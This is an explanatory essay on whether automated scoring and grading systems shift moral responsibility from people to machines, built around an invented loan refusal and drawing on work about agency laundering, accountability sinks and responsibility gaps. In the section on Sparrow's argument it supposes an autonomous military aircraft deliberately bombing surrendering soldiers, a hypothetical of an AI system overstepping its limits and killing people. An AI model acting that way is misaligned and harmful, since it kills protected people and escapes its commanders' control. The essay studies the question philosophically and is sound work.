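# Whether automated grading and scoring systems shift moral responsibility from people to machines

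## What "shifting responsibility to a machine" could mean

A scoring system is software that turns recorded facts about a person or an object into a grade, a rank or a number for use in a decision. Lenders have used such systems for decades. Schools, courts, welfare offices and armies now use them too, often for work that once depended on an official's judgement. Critics say this shifts moral responsibility from people to machines, while defenders say that it doesn't or that the shift does no harm. The two sides often mean different things by "responsibility" and "shift", and an invented case helps distinguish the meanings.

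Ruth is a loan officer at a bank. For years she read each application herself, and when an applicant had missed payments because of illness, she could accept that reason and lend anyway. Then the bank's head of lending bought a scoring system from an outside firm. The firm is usually called the developer, and the bank is called the deployer because it chooses to use the system for real decisions. Ruth now types in each application and the system returns a score. Daniel, an applicant, missed three monthly payments in a row while he was in hospital. He has since recovered and gone back to work, and he brings a letter from his doctor, but the system has no field for illness. His score is below the bank's minimum, and the bank refuses the loan.

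### What goes in and what comes out

American credit scores work much like the one in Daniel's case. *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2023) describes the main commercial scores as statistical models that use a person's credit file to estimate the chance of default over the next 24 months. "Default" typically means paying less than the minimum due for three consecutive months. FICO, whose scores most American lenders use, says payment history counts for 35% of the score, amounts owed for 30%, length of credit history for 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types for 10% each. None of these inputs records why a payment was late. As Gibbs and colleagues point out, a borrower who fell behind after a layoff or a health shock looks the same in the score as one who was careless about paying.

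Illness is therefore an omitted variable, a fact that a human decision-maker could have considered but the system does not take in. Some human decision-makers did consider it. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), underwriters used to judge applications from their own experience, and lenders sometimes gave weight to a borrower's explanation of past trouble. The report also describes this method as slow, costly and prone to inconsistency, because different underwriters weighed the same facts differently.

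Credit scores leave out variables for different reasons. American law keeps out race and sex. Lenders and scoring firms usually leave out income by custom, and payday loans are absent because traditional credit files do not contain them. Illness seems to be missing mostly for the same reason as payday loans. *Consumer credit scoring* (2004), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, drew on a national sample of credit records and found that ignoring local economic conditions and personal "trigger events" can make scores less effective. It attributed the difficulty of including them largely to the limits of the credit agencies' databases. So the records at Daniel's bank may have had no place for illness, without anyone there having decided that it should not count.

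The score is a rescaled probability. If *p* is the estimated chance of default, the score has the form *a* + *b* × ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), where *a* and *b* are constants that set the scale, typically from 300 to 850. Suppose that 600 points means odds of 8 to 1 that a borrower will repay, and that every 50 points doubles the odds. A fall from 600 to 500 then raises the chance of default from about 11% to 33%, while a fall from 800 to 700 raises it from under 1% to about 3%. The formula doesn't determine what chance of default is too high, so the head of lending had to choose the minimum score. Daniel would have got his loan with the same score if that minimum had been lower.

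A score only estimates or ranks. If the bank sets up the system to print "refuse" next to Daniel's number, the output is a recommendation to Ruth. If the system sends Daniel the refusal letter before anyone has looked at his file, the decision is automatic. The Federal Reserve's report notes that lenders use scores both to support an underwriter's judgement and as the sole basis for a decision.

The arrangements differ in how much discretion they leave Ruth, meaning authority to weigh the facts of a case and depart from the usual result. A decision that departs from the system's output is an override. The type of output is only a rough guide to how much discretion she has. If a bank gave its officers only a score and strictly required them to refuse everyone below 620, Ruth would have less discretion than if she received a recommendation she was free to ignore.

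### Causing, deserving blame, answering and paying

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate several senses of "responsible", building on a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The weakest is causing an outcome. They suggest that something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together enough to bring the outcome about. Daniel's missed payments, the formula's weights, the bank's minimum score and Ruth's typing all pass that test. The scoring system is therefore a cause of the refusal, but that settles very little because Daniel's illness is a cause too.

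People can cause harm without deserving blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. The missing field for illness raises a further problem because it is an omission, and some philosophers doubt that an absence can cause anything. But according to the same entry, a failure to act can support responsibility when the outcome would not have happened without it. Anyone who could have asked for the field but didn't could therefore still be responsible.

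Blameworthiness means deserving blame for an outcome. Porter and colleagues hold that it requires both bringing the outcome about by choice and falling short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. Ruth, the head of lending and the firm's engineers could all be blameworthy in this sense. So could the bank, because Porter and colleagues treat institutions as moral agents, though only through the people who make them up. They exclude the software because it cannot choose to act otherwise, a starting assumption that not every philosopher shares.

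Being answerable is different again. A person is answerable for a decision if others can rightly ask them to explain and justify it. *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, van den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022), a study of a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, describes something close to this, which it calls accountability: a duty to give an account of one's actions and of why one is not to blame. A good enough account can clear the person who gives it. The head of lending might tell Daniel that officers used to accept illness as an excuse from some customers and not from others, and that the bank wanted to stop this. Daniel may not be satisfied, but he has had an answer. Ruth cannot give him that answer. She can vouch that she typed in his details correctly, but she does not know why a missed payment lowers the score by as much as it does.

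Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair a harm, and it can exist without blame. If a court found that Ruth had negligently copied another customer's missed payments into Daniel's file, the bank might have to pay even though its managers had done nothing wrong, because the law often makes employers liable for the wrongs of their staff. Conversely, turning away a man because he was once ill may be lawful and still deserve blame. Software cannot be liable, since no legal system treats it as a legal person.

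The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum distinguished liability from accountability, and the distinction bears on Daniel's case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), establishing liability means finding someone to compensate the victim, and once that person is found, the others can go free. Accountability in Nissenbaum's sense applies to everyone connected with the outcome. Even if the bank paid compensation, the head of lending would have just as much to explain.

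### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers think a person can be blamed for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lays out these two conditions.

A person can know everything relevant to a decision and still have no control over it. Suppose that Ruth reads the doctor's letter, sees that Daniel is about to be denied a loan and thinks this is wrong, but the software gives her no way to change the result and nobody above her hears appeals. She could refuse to process the application, but Daniel still wouldn't get the loan. It would be unfair to blame her for the denial.

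A person can have control over a result without knowing what their actions do. Suppose instead that Ruth can override any result, and that her screen has a box marked "comments". Her training has led her to believe, wrongly, that whatever she types there feeds into the score. She enters Daniel's illness, sees the low score and concludes that the system has already allowed for it. In the Encyclopedia's own example, John also lacks knowledge rather than control. He presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch, but it starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm.

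Ignorance is a weaker excuse when it is a person's own fault. John looks worse if he threw away the instruction booklet or walked past a sign that explained the button, and most philosophers think that such culpable ignorance does not fully excuse. The head of lending would be in John's position if the system came with a list of its inputs and he never opened it. Some philosophers ask whether he knew he was doing something wrong when he put the list aside. If he did not, they say, blame has to rest on an earlier choice that he knew was wrong, and often there will be none. Applied consistently, this argument would excuse a great deal of ordinary wrongdoing. Its opponents point to people like the babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. Most of us would still blame the babysitter, even though the danger never crossed the babysitter's mind.

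Philosophers also disagree about what a person must have foreseen to be blameworthy for a harm, a dispute that matters more for scoring systems than for treadmills. Some say the person must have foreseen exactly that kind of harm, and others that it is enough to have foreseen that someone would be harmed. The engineers never met Daniel and could not have predicted what would happen to him, but they could easily have predicted that ignoring illness in the score would lead to the rejection of some people who had been ill and could now repay. That foresight is enough under the looser standard. The strict standard would often give an excuse to people who build systems for use on thousands of strangers, which seems a good reason to prefer the looser one.

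Control also comes in degrees. Sattlegger and colleagues argue that officials who work through a system they cannot inspect come to depend on it for their beliefs about a case, so they have no independent reasons for overruling it. This fits an officer who distrusts a number but has no other information. It fits Ruth less well, because the doctor's letter gives her a reason independent of the system, which leaves out illness. But she cannot tell how much the letter should change the estimate.

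### Three claims in one phrase

Suppose Daniel complains and Ruth tells him the computer decided. An observer who calls this a shift of responsibility to the machine could be making any of three claims.

The observer might mean that Ruth's responsibility has passed to the system. That can be true only if software can meet the conditions for blame, or some revised version of them. Porter and colleagues reject all talk of such a transfer as illegitimate.

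The observer might instead mean that responsibility has disappeared. Ruth had no control, the head of lending did not foresee the harm, and the engineers built what the bank had ordered. Daniel has suffered something that seems to call for blame, but nobody is to blame for it. On this reading, the machine has not become responsible either. Establishing the claim would require showing that everyone connected with the system has a sound excuse.

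The remaining possibility is that people are still responsible, but their responsibility has become hard to see. Perhaps the head of lending knew that the score ignored illness and was glad to no longer have to argue with applicants. In that case he meets both conditions for blame, but Daniel doesn't find out because he is told that "the computer decided."

Daniel gets the same letter and the same reply from Ruth whether nobody is to blame or somebody is hiding that they are. His frustration is therefore poor evidence for either claim. The useful evidence is what people inside the bank knew and what they could have changed. The answer may also differ between kinds of responsibility. The system can take over much of the causal role while the bank remains liable and nobody deserves blame.

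A change in which people decide can also be mistaken for a shift to the machine. The Encyclopedia's entry on computing describes research by Bovens and Zouridis on public offices that automated student loans, benefits and speeding fines. Responsibility for decisions moved from front-line officials to the managers and computer experts who turned the rules into code. Similarly, at the bank, Daniel can still talk to Ruth, but the head of lending and the engineers now decide cases like his before he applies.

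Writers mostly defend one of four views. Some hold that officials engage in agency laundering, which means using scoring systems to obscure their own responsibility so that others cannot demand an account from them. Others hold that these systems open a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame but no one meets the conditions for it. Their opponents reply that the deployer does meet those conditions. A smaller group argues that the machine itself can bear responsibility of some kind. Defenders of scoring maintain that leaving facts out can be a legitimate choice that limits officials' discretion for good reasons and that its makers can defend publicly.

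## The view that officials hide behind the computer

People who accuse officials of hiding behind a computer think the officials are as responsible as before and have found a way not to answer for what they do. Applied to Daniel's bank, the argument goes like this:

1. Loan officers used to accept illness as a reason to lend to someone who had missed payments.
2. Someone built or bought a scoring system that has no field for illness.
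3. Ruth can therefore no longer act on that reason, even when she believes it.
4. When Daniel complains, Ruth's superior tells him that the system decided.
5. Daniel has nobody left to persuade, because Ruth cannot change the result and her superior will not discuss it.
6. The people who arranged things this way owe Daniel an explanation, and they are using the system to avoid giving one.

The steps up to and including the claim that Daniel has nobody to persuade are factual, and an investigator could check them by reading the bank's files and interviewing its staff. The last step is partly moral because it assumes that the bank owes its reasons to the people it turns away.

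Any of the argument's factual claims may be false. Ruth's colleagues may have accepted illness as an excuse only from customers they liked, or the bank may let her override the score. The head of lending chose to rely on a system that doesn't account for illness, and that choice is enough for the argument even if no one left illness out on purpose.

The claim that Ruth can't act on the illness is partly a claim about how software works. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, discusses a loan case much like Daniel's. It points out that a computer can process only the kinds of data it is equipped to receive, so it can't consider a new kind of reason. The essay also concedes that extra facts sometimes count against an applicant, and that human advisers make mistakes and can be prejudiced. So people didn't necessarily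 make better decisions just because they considered more.

Critics may mean by the moral step that the bank wronged Daniel by ignoring his illness, or only that it owes him its reasons. The second claim is weaker and easier to defend, and it is enough to support the charge of hiding. A bank might have an excellent reason to ignore illness and still wrong Daniel by telling him that nobody had decided anything.

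### Weizenbaum's systems without authors

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made this charge against military and political planners during the Vietnam War. He set out the argument in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972), an article published in *Science* four years before his best-known book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He had in mind the programs that helped select targets in Vietnam and the Pentagon's war games. Teams built these systems over many years, and most of the programmers had left by the time a system came into use. Nobody understood the resulting patchwork of techniques as a whole, so decisions rested on rules that no one could state. The rules also became very hard to change, because any large alteration was likely to stop the system working.

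Weizenbaum contrasted the military systems with Mathlab, a complicated program for applied mathematics that he did not object to. Programming errors aside, a user who rejected one of Mathlab's results was disagreeing with a known mathematical theory and could argue against it. An officer who doubted a target in Vietnam had no such theory to dispute. Weizenbaum recalled that his father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written". Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author, work out the author's values and disagree. He thought the Pentagon's systems had no authors in that sense.

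He concluded that responsibility had "altogether evaporated". The reading most consistent with the rest of the essay is that people still had a duty to answer for their actions but were no longer ready or able to do so, not literally that nobody was responsible. He accused policy makers of abdicating their responsibility, which implies that they had it. He also held computer scientists responsible for the consequences of their work, like everyone else, and called it thoroughly immoral to build something on the grounds that someone else would build it anyway.

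The essay contains little evidence about what officers and officials did. Weizenbaum described no particular target and quoted no official who had blamed a machine. He is convincing about how large programs came into being, a subject he knew.

The book also claimed that computers ought not to do some tasks, even if they can. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford computer scientist Buchanan (1976) replied that treating people as anonymous is sometimes desirable, as in voting. He admitted that managers of many sorts had handed some responsibility to technology, but he blamed the managers for this. A competent manager, he wrote, understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override it. He also wanted programs that could display their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions, so that a manager could accept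 responsibility for the output.

This is a weaker defence than it looks. Ruth cannot follow Buchanan's advice, because the bank doesn't give her the explanation or the power she would need to do so. Her superior can, and if he doesn't bother, he is to blame by Buchanan's standard.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Helen Nissenbaum, the philosopher who separated accountability from liability, gave the worry a more systematic form in a 1996 essay. Her main example was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), with Nissenbaum among them, restate the four barriers to accountability that she described:

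- Many hands: so many people contribute to an outcome that it becomes hard to say which of them is responsible.
- Bugs: developers shrug off responsibility by treating software errors as unavoidable.
- The computer as scapegoat: people shift the blame to a computer as if it were a moral actor.
- Ownership without liability: companies own software and profit from it while denying responsibility for the harm it does.

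Scapegoating is the barrier closest to the charge of hiding. A familiar example is Boris Johnson's remark that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed England's exam grades in 2020. The other barriers can arise without anyone hiding. Engineers, data suppliers and managers may all be sincerely unsure which of them determined what happened to Daniel. Bugs played little part in his case, since the system did exactly what its specification required. But a bank could still make a similar excuse by calling the missing field a known limitation of all such systems.

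*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) revisits the four barriers and traces them to the way people produce software and fit it into institutions, and to the mystique around computers. On this account, the barriers are not inherent in software, so an organisation could remove them. The paper also suggests that accountability can disappear without anyone wanting it to, because when software replaces people, the accountability they carried can go with them. Ruth's old job included listening to excuses and answering for her verdict. After the bank took the verdict away from her, someone else had to answer for it, and the bank may never have considered who.

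### Agency laundering

The charge of hiding needs a test that separates hiding from ordinary delegation, since managers delegate all the time and for good reasons. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, propose one. They compare the practice with money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with honest takings so that it looks clean. On their definition, a person or organisation launders its agency when all of these conditions hold:

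1. It is morally responsible with respect to some domain.
2. It ensures that something else, which may be a process, a person or another body, has some causal responsibility in that domain.
3. It ascribes morally relevant qualities to what this other thing does, such as neutrality or reliability, either openly or by implication.
4. By doing so, it obscures the extent of its own causal responsibility.
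5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for events in the domain for which it is morally responsible.

In their first example, which involves no computer, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do it, but dreads the anger of the colleagues who teach it. So the chair hands the decision to a committee of people who already want the subject gone. When the colleagues protest, the chair says that the committee decided. Abolishing the subject may have been right, but it was wrong to stop the colleagues from asking for the chair's real reasons.

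In a variant, the chair also wants the subject gone and expects any committee to agree, but sets one up because they are committed to running the department democratically. Here the chair has to account only for forming the committee, and can do so truthfully. The case therefore doesn't meet the last condition and doesn't count as laundering.

The same distinction applies at the bank. The head of lending is delegating honestly if he bought the scoring system to make officers' decisions consistent and says so to anyone who asks. Rubel and colleagues say much the same about an agency that adopts a risk score to replace arbitrary human assessments and admits the score's biases. But if the head of lending bought the same software to avoid arguing with people who had been ill, and tells Daniel that it is objective, that is laundering.

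Rubel and colleagues apply their test to a 2017 case. Reporters at ProPublica found that Facebook's automated advertising system offered a category called "Jew hater", with more than 2,200 members. The system flagged that audience as too small to advertise to effectively and suggested adding other groups, including people interested in the "Second Amendment". Facebook approved the reporters' advertisement with minor changes. The company later said that algorithms had created the categories from what users had entered in their profiles, and promised to deal with the problem. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said it had "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way".

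Rubel and colleagues find that Facebook met every condition. It had authority over its platform and already restricted some advertisements, so it could not plausibly claim to be a mere conduit. It let algorithms assemble the categories and propose new ones. By selling advertisements on that basis without human review, it implied that the categories were relevant and the results acceptable. The algorithms' role then drew attention away from Facebook's choice to build such a system and save the labour of supervising it. Sandberg's answer was about what the company had foreseen, but on this analysis Facebook owed the public its reasons for that choice.

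The Facebook example fits less well than that of the department chair. The chair knew what the committee would decide, whereas Rubel and colleagues accept that Facebook did not anticipate the abuse. The chair's reply was also misleading, while Facebook's statement about the algorithms was true but incomplete. Rubel and colleagues answer that a merely negligent company can still launder whatever agency it had, and that Facebook's promise to fix the problem shows it was within the company's control. This is a good argument for Facebook's responsibility but a weaker one for concealment, because a first public statement that leaves something out is not yet a refusal to explain. The argument for concealment would be stronger if someone had asked Facebook directly why nobody checked the categories and the company had pointed to the algorithm again.

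Two practices at Uber illustrate the definition more clearly. Uber's app reminds drivers when they are close to an earnings goal, which keeps some of them driving. The company openly describes this as an incentive, so Rubel and colleagues see no laundering. The app also tells drivers when higher "surge" fares are likely. Drivers who respond add to the supply of cars, which makes the higher fares less likely, and some arrive to find only the normal rate. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick said the market, not the company, set the price. Rubel and colleagues count that as laundering, because Uber designed the surge system and sent the prompts. They conclude the same about Houston's school district, which used software scores as grounds for dismissing teachers.

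### Accountability sinks

The writer Dan Davies describes a similar result without assuming that anyone is concealing anything. In his book *The Unaccountability Machine*, he calls a rule or procedure an accountability sink if it makes a decision for which no one can be held accountable. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on the book, illustrates the idea with a hotel. An executive cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. Later a guest arrives to find no room ready and complains to a clerk, who can offer only a voucher. The complaint never reaches the executive. For Davies, an accountability sink must break the link that would let people affected by a decision influence the system.

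*Accountability Sinks* quotes at length one of Davies's own cases, from Schiphol Airport near Amsterdam in April 1999. A flight from Beijing brought 440 ground squirrels without the necessary import papers. Staff could not forward them to the customer in Athens, and nobody could send them back. A Dutch government department ordered their destruction, and the staff put them through an industrial shredder. The managers of KLM, the airline, later called the order unethical and said their employees had acted correctly in a formal sense but had made an "assessment mistake". As far as Davies could reconstruct the reasoning, officials had expected the threat of destruction to make people careful with paperwork, and had not expected to carry it out often. The only safeguard was the chance that an employee would disobey the government's order.

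Davies also proposes what he calls the fundamental law of accountability, which holds that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This explains why shouting at an airline's gate attendant feels both tempting and unfair, since the attendant conveys the decision but cannot change it.

The law is close to the control condition for blame, but it leaves out knowledge. A Working Library partly fills that gap by combining the law with the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's idea that an account is a story someone can tell about how a thing happened. On this view, a person is accountable only if they can change the decision and understand what they are trying to achieve. The law should also specify when the person must have had that power. If only present power counted, the head of lending could escape accountability by ordering a system that even he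 could not override. It makes more sense to count the power he had when he placed the order.

Some accountability sinks form without anyone planning them. In an example from *Accountability Sinks*, a couple who keep quarrelling about the washing-up agree to alternate weeks. One of them falls ill and the plates pile up, but the other feels no duty to wash them because it is not their week. The same essay describes a credit company whose cards had room for only 24 characters. When employees noticed that some applicants had longer names, the business team decided to reject those applicants, since there were few of them, and never told them why. The team seems to have wanted to avoid redesigning the card, not to create an accountability sink.

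Laundering always involves someone who owes an account of a decision and obscures their own part in it. A sink needs only a broken connection between the people a decision affects and the people who could change it. The two are easier to tell apart by their remedies than by intent, because Rubel and colleagues leave open whether a person can launder their agency inadvertently. If the head of lending published his reasons for ignoring illness, he would no longer be laundering his agency, but Daniel might still find that no one could reconsider his case. If the bank instead opened an appeals desk, Daniel might get his loan while the head of lending kept telling everyone that the system had made the original decision.

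Sinks are not always bad, because shielding someone from blame can make it easier for them to give an honest account. In 1991 an air traffic controller in Los Angeles, Robin Lee Wascher, cleared a jet to land on a runway where a smaller plane was waiting, and 35 people died. She told her supervisor what she believed had happened and later testified in full. Nobody punished her. Investigators could then deal with the faulty radar, poor visibility and distracting extra duties that could have led any of her colleagues to make the same mistake.

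### What software adds to a rulebook

Organisations refused people by rule long before they had computers, and a clerk could say "it's the policy" as easily as Ruth says "it's the computer". Several of the cases above support this objection. People sent the squirrels to the shredder without using software, and the department chair relied only on a committee. In the preface to his book, reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1976), Weizenbaum agreed that people had begun remaking the world in the image of the computer well before electronic computers existed. A Working Library likewise describes AI as an expansion of something organisations already did well.

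The objection doesn't excuse anyone, because hiding behind a rulebook is also a way to avoid responsibility. But critics do need to say what difference the software makes. One difference is that software can remove the chance to disobey. Ruth could have quietly broken a paper rule, and the airport staff could have refused to start the shredder. When a program sends out refusals by itself, nobody has that chance. Davies would not rely much on disobedience, because he thinks it unrealistic to expect people who follow orders 99 times to rebel on the hundredth. His doubt fits the airport better than the bank, where officers like Ruth used to make exceptions as part of their job.

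Some programs are also harder to understand than any rulebook. A customer who saw a written rule against lending to anyone with three missed payments could guess what its author valued, and object. Weizenbaum complained that the patchwork systems he described made this impossible. A simple formula with published weights does not have this problem. It may even be easier to challenge than the judgement it replaced, because anyone can run it again with different facts, while an underwriter's reasons from ten years ago are probably lost. Buchanan was asking for software of this sort when requesting programs that people could question.

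Software may also be more believable than a committee as a neutral party. Officials can launder responsibility through a process only if other people accept the qualities they ascribe to it. Colleagues can suspect that a committee was rigged when they see who sat on it, but a three-digit score has no names attached, and the mystique around computers may lead people to trust it more than they should. It would take experiments to show how much this protects officials from blame.

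### The clerk who could do nothing

Another objection is that it seems unfair to accuse Ruth of hiding, since she had no discretion and is not to blame for the refusal. This is mostly right about Ruth, and Davies's law supports it, because she could not change the decision. Blaming her would make her what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Rubel and colleagues add that an organisation can launder its agency through a person as well as through a machine. The head of lending could do this by assuring Daniel that a trained officer had handled his application.

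Ruth's excuse has limits. If she knows that the system has no field for illness, she can tell Daniel so instead of saying that the computer decided. She can also send his letter to someone senior. Neither step gets him the loan, but both are within her control, and he learns from the first whom to ask next.

The accusation then applies to whoever chose the system, set the minimum score or decided that officers could not override it. Daniel would have to show that this person knew what the system left out, or could easily have found out, and still answered him by pointing to the computer. If the head of lending and the engineers have excuses as good as Ruth's, nobody at the bank is hiding behind the computer.

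## The view that no one is responsible, and the reply that the deployers are

If the head of lending and the engineers do have excuses as good as Ruth's, then nobody is to blame for what happened to Daniel, and there is a responsibility gap. Some philosophers expect that machines capable of learning will produce many such gaps. Most of their opponents reply that the deployer remains responsible because the deployer chose to use the machine.

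### Machines that their makers cannot predict

Andreas Matthias brought the term into the debate about AI in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The paper starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave and, by supplying a manual, transfers control to the operator, who can then predict what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

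A learning machine doesn't fit this scheme because it changes its own rules as it works. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and his absence from a meeting causes a large financial loss. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. Nor could it have removed all such errors in advance, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. The argument runs:

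1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Some machines go on learning in use, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what they will do in a particular case.
3. Nobody, therefore, has enough control over some of what these machines do to be responsible for it.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
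5. Society will therefore face harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

A system for diagnosing lung cancer illustrates why people won't give these machines up. It looks for cancer cells in biopsy images and is useful in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. The designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. A healthy patient who receives a false diagnosis may suffer badly, but Matthias thinks the programmer did the best anyone could. Having a pathologist check every result would defeat the purpose of using the system.

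This example doesn't quite support Matthias's argument. The designers knew there would be false alarms and chose to risk them for a good reason, so they can offer the patient a justification rather than the excuse that they didn't know.

Matthias considers predictions about large numbers of cases. For example, a manufacturer might know that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He dismisses such figures in a footnote because they don't guarantee that any given lift will work properly. But if responsibility requires foreseeing only the kind of harm, not the particular case, a statistic can give someone enough foresight to be responsible. Matthias also grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling risky lifts without a proper warning. He calls that "a different point", but it is central to the case for blaming the deployer.

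### Sparrow's three suspects

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) applies the worry to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but none that could justify the killing. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it when the pilot is a machine.

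The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on that risk. A system that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

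Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage accepts that some shells may land off target. Sparrow thinks the comparison is good enough for the weapons that existed when he wrote, but that it fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions without determining them.

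That leaves the weapon, which Sparrow rules out because he thinks nobody could punish a machine that cannot suffer. He also holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, because enemies are owed that much respect and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children can make decisions that their commander does not control, yet they don't understand enough to be responsible for killing. When child armies kill civilians, Sparrow says, nobody is responsible for the deaths. That seems wrong. Most people would blame the adult who armed the children, and would blame him more because he couldn't control them. If the comparison holds, it counts against an officer who launches a weapon he knows he cannot control.

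### What goes missing

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal scholar John Danaher asks which kind of responsibility machines threaten, and considers compensation an easier problem than punishment. A legislature can make firms pay without proof of fault, or set up an insurance fund for victims. Neither will satisfy a victim who wants to see a wrongdoer punished.

According to Danaher, psychological evidence shows that people who suffer harm look for someone who deserves punishment. As robots do more, they will cause more harm. The robots will probably lack the mental capacities that guilt requires, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless. People will then want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, which Danaher calls the retribution gap. After a fatal accident with a self-driving car, for example, the victim's family might demand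 that an engineer go to prison, even though no engineer could reasonably have expected the car to behave as it did. Danaher fears that people will find scapegoats, or lose trust in the legal system if it refuses to punish them.

A believer in retribution could answer that no guilty person escapes punishment in such a case, and Danaher concedes this. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (Kraaijeveld, 2020) also criticizes the argument, by attacking the intuitions behind the desire to punish. Even if those intuitions are unreliable, people will still have them, so the risk of scapegoating remains. The retribution gap is better evidence about how victims will react than about who is responsible.

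*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four problems that people have treated as a single "responsibility gap".

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A car with an automated driving system has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. |
| Moral accountability | The ability to explain one's reasons to other people | A doctor cannot tell a patient why a diagnostic system reached its result. |
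| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public decision | A state uses a private contractor's software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractor cannot or will not say why it went wrong. |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfil it | A manager at a technology company sincerely believes that protecting users' privacy is not her job. |

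Matthias and Sparrow were writing about the culpability gap. The other responsibility gaps can exist even when somebody deserves blame. The manager in the table, for example, may deserve blame because she never asked what her duties were.

### Tracing blame back to the decision to deploy

A drunk driver may have no control over the car at the moment of the crash, but people still blame the driver, who had control earlier, when deciding to drink. *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Munch, Mainz and Bjerring, 2023) uses this case to explain the reply that philosophers call tracing. According to this reply, if nobody controls a machine when it does harm, the person who controlled whether to use it is responsible. In Sparrow's case that is the officer who launched the aircraft, and at the bank it is the head of lending.

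The history of lifts offers some support. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* recounts that a century ago, operators closed the doors and worked the lever. After automatic lifts replaced them, responsibility for an accident passed to the manufacturer for a bad design, the building's owner for poor maintenance or the passenger for misuse. The essay's author knows of nobody who complained of a responsibility gap. Those lifts followed fixed instructions, though, while the lift that stranded the executive in Matthias's example had rewritten its own instructions.

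The best answer to tracing is that a deployer, unlike the drunk driver, may have done nothing wrong before the harm occurred. In the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!*, the philosopher Eva Schmidt describes a company that fully automates its hiring. The developers test the system for discrimination and find none, and an independent organisation that the company trusts certifies it as free of bias. The system still rejects a Black woman because of a bias that appears only for a rare combination of race and gender. Tracing leads back to the decisions to build and buy the system, which everyone seems to have made carefully.

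Danaher adds that even a careless decision to deploy may deserve much less blame than the resulting harm seems to warrant. He thinks it would be unfair to close this gap by declaring it reckless to build any powerful autonomous machine, since people don't treat the makers of other useful devices that way.

Schmidt's case could also be a blameless accident, like the collapse of a well-built bridge. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute this comparison to the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who accept some gaps in blame as long as society keeps the risk to each person as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while the dispute about AI is largely about what reasonable care means for a learning system. Their objection is fair, but that uncertainty doesn't excuse a deployer who took no care. Tracing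 still holds responsible anyone who knew, or could easily have found out, what kind of harm a system would do.

### The commander and the subordinate

Officers are responsible for what their soldiers do, even though they don't control every movement. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can therefore solve Sparrow's problem. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, gives a related reason for denying that there is a responsibility gap. The argument for a gap assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, which he thinks is false. A commander who sends a platoon into a village doesn't decide where each soldier aims, but could have kept the platoon back or sent a better-trained one. A commander has the same choices with an autonomous weapon.

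Military writers also argue that commanders remain responsible. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from the American defence institute DKI APCSS, warns that confidence scores and layers of computation can let leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised and not their own act. It proposes reasserting the responsibilities of human command. But telling commanders that they are responsible does not show that they meet the conditions for blame.

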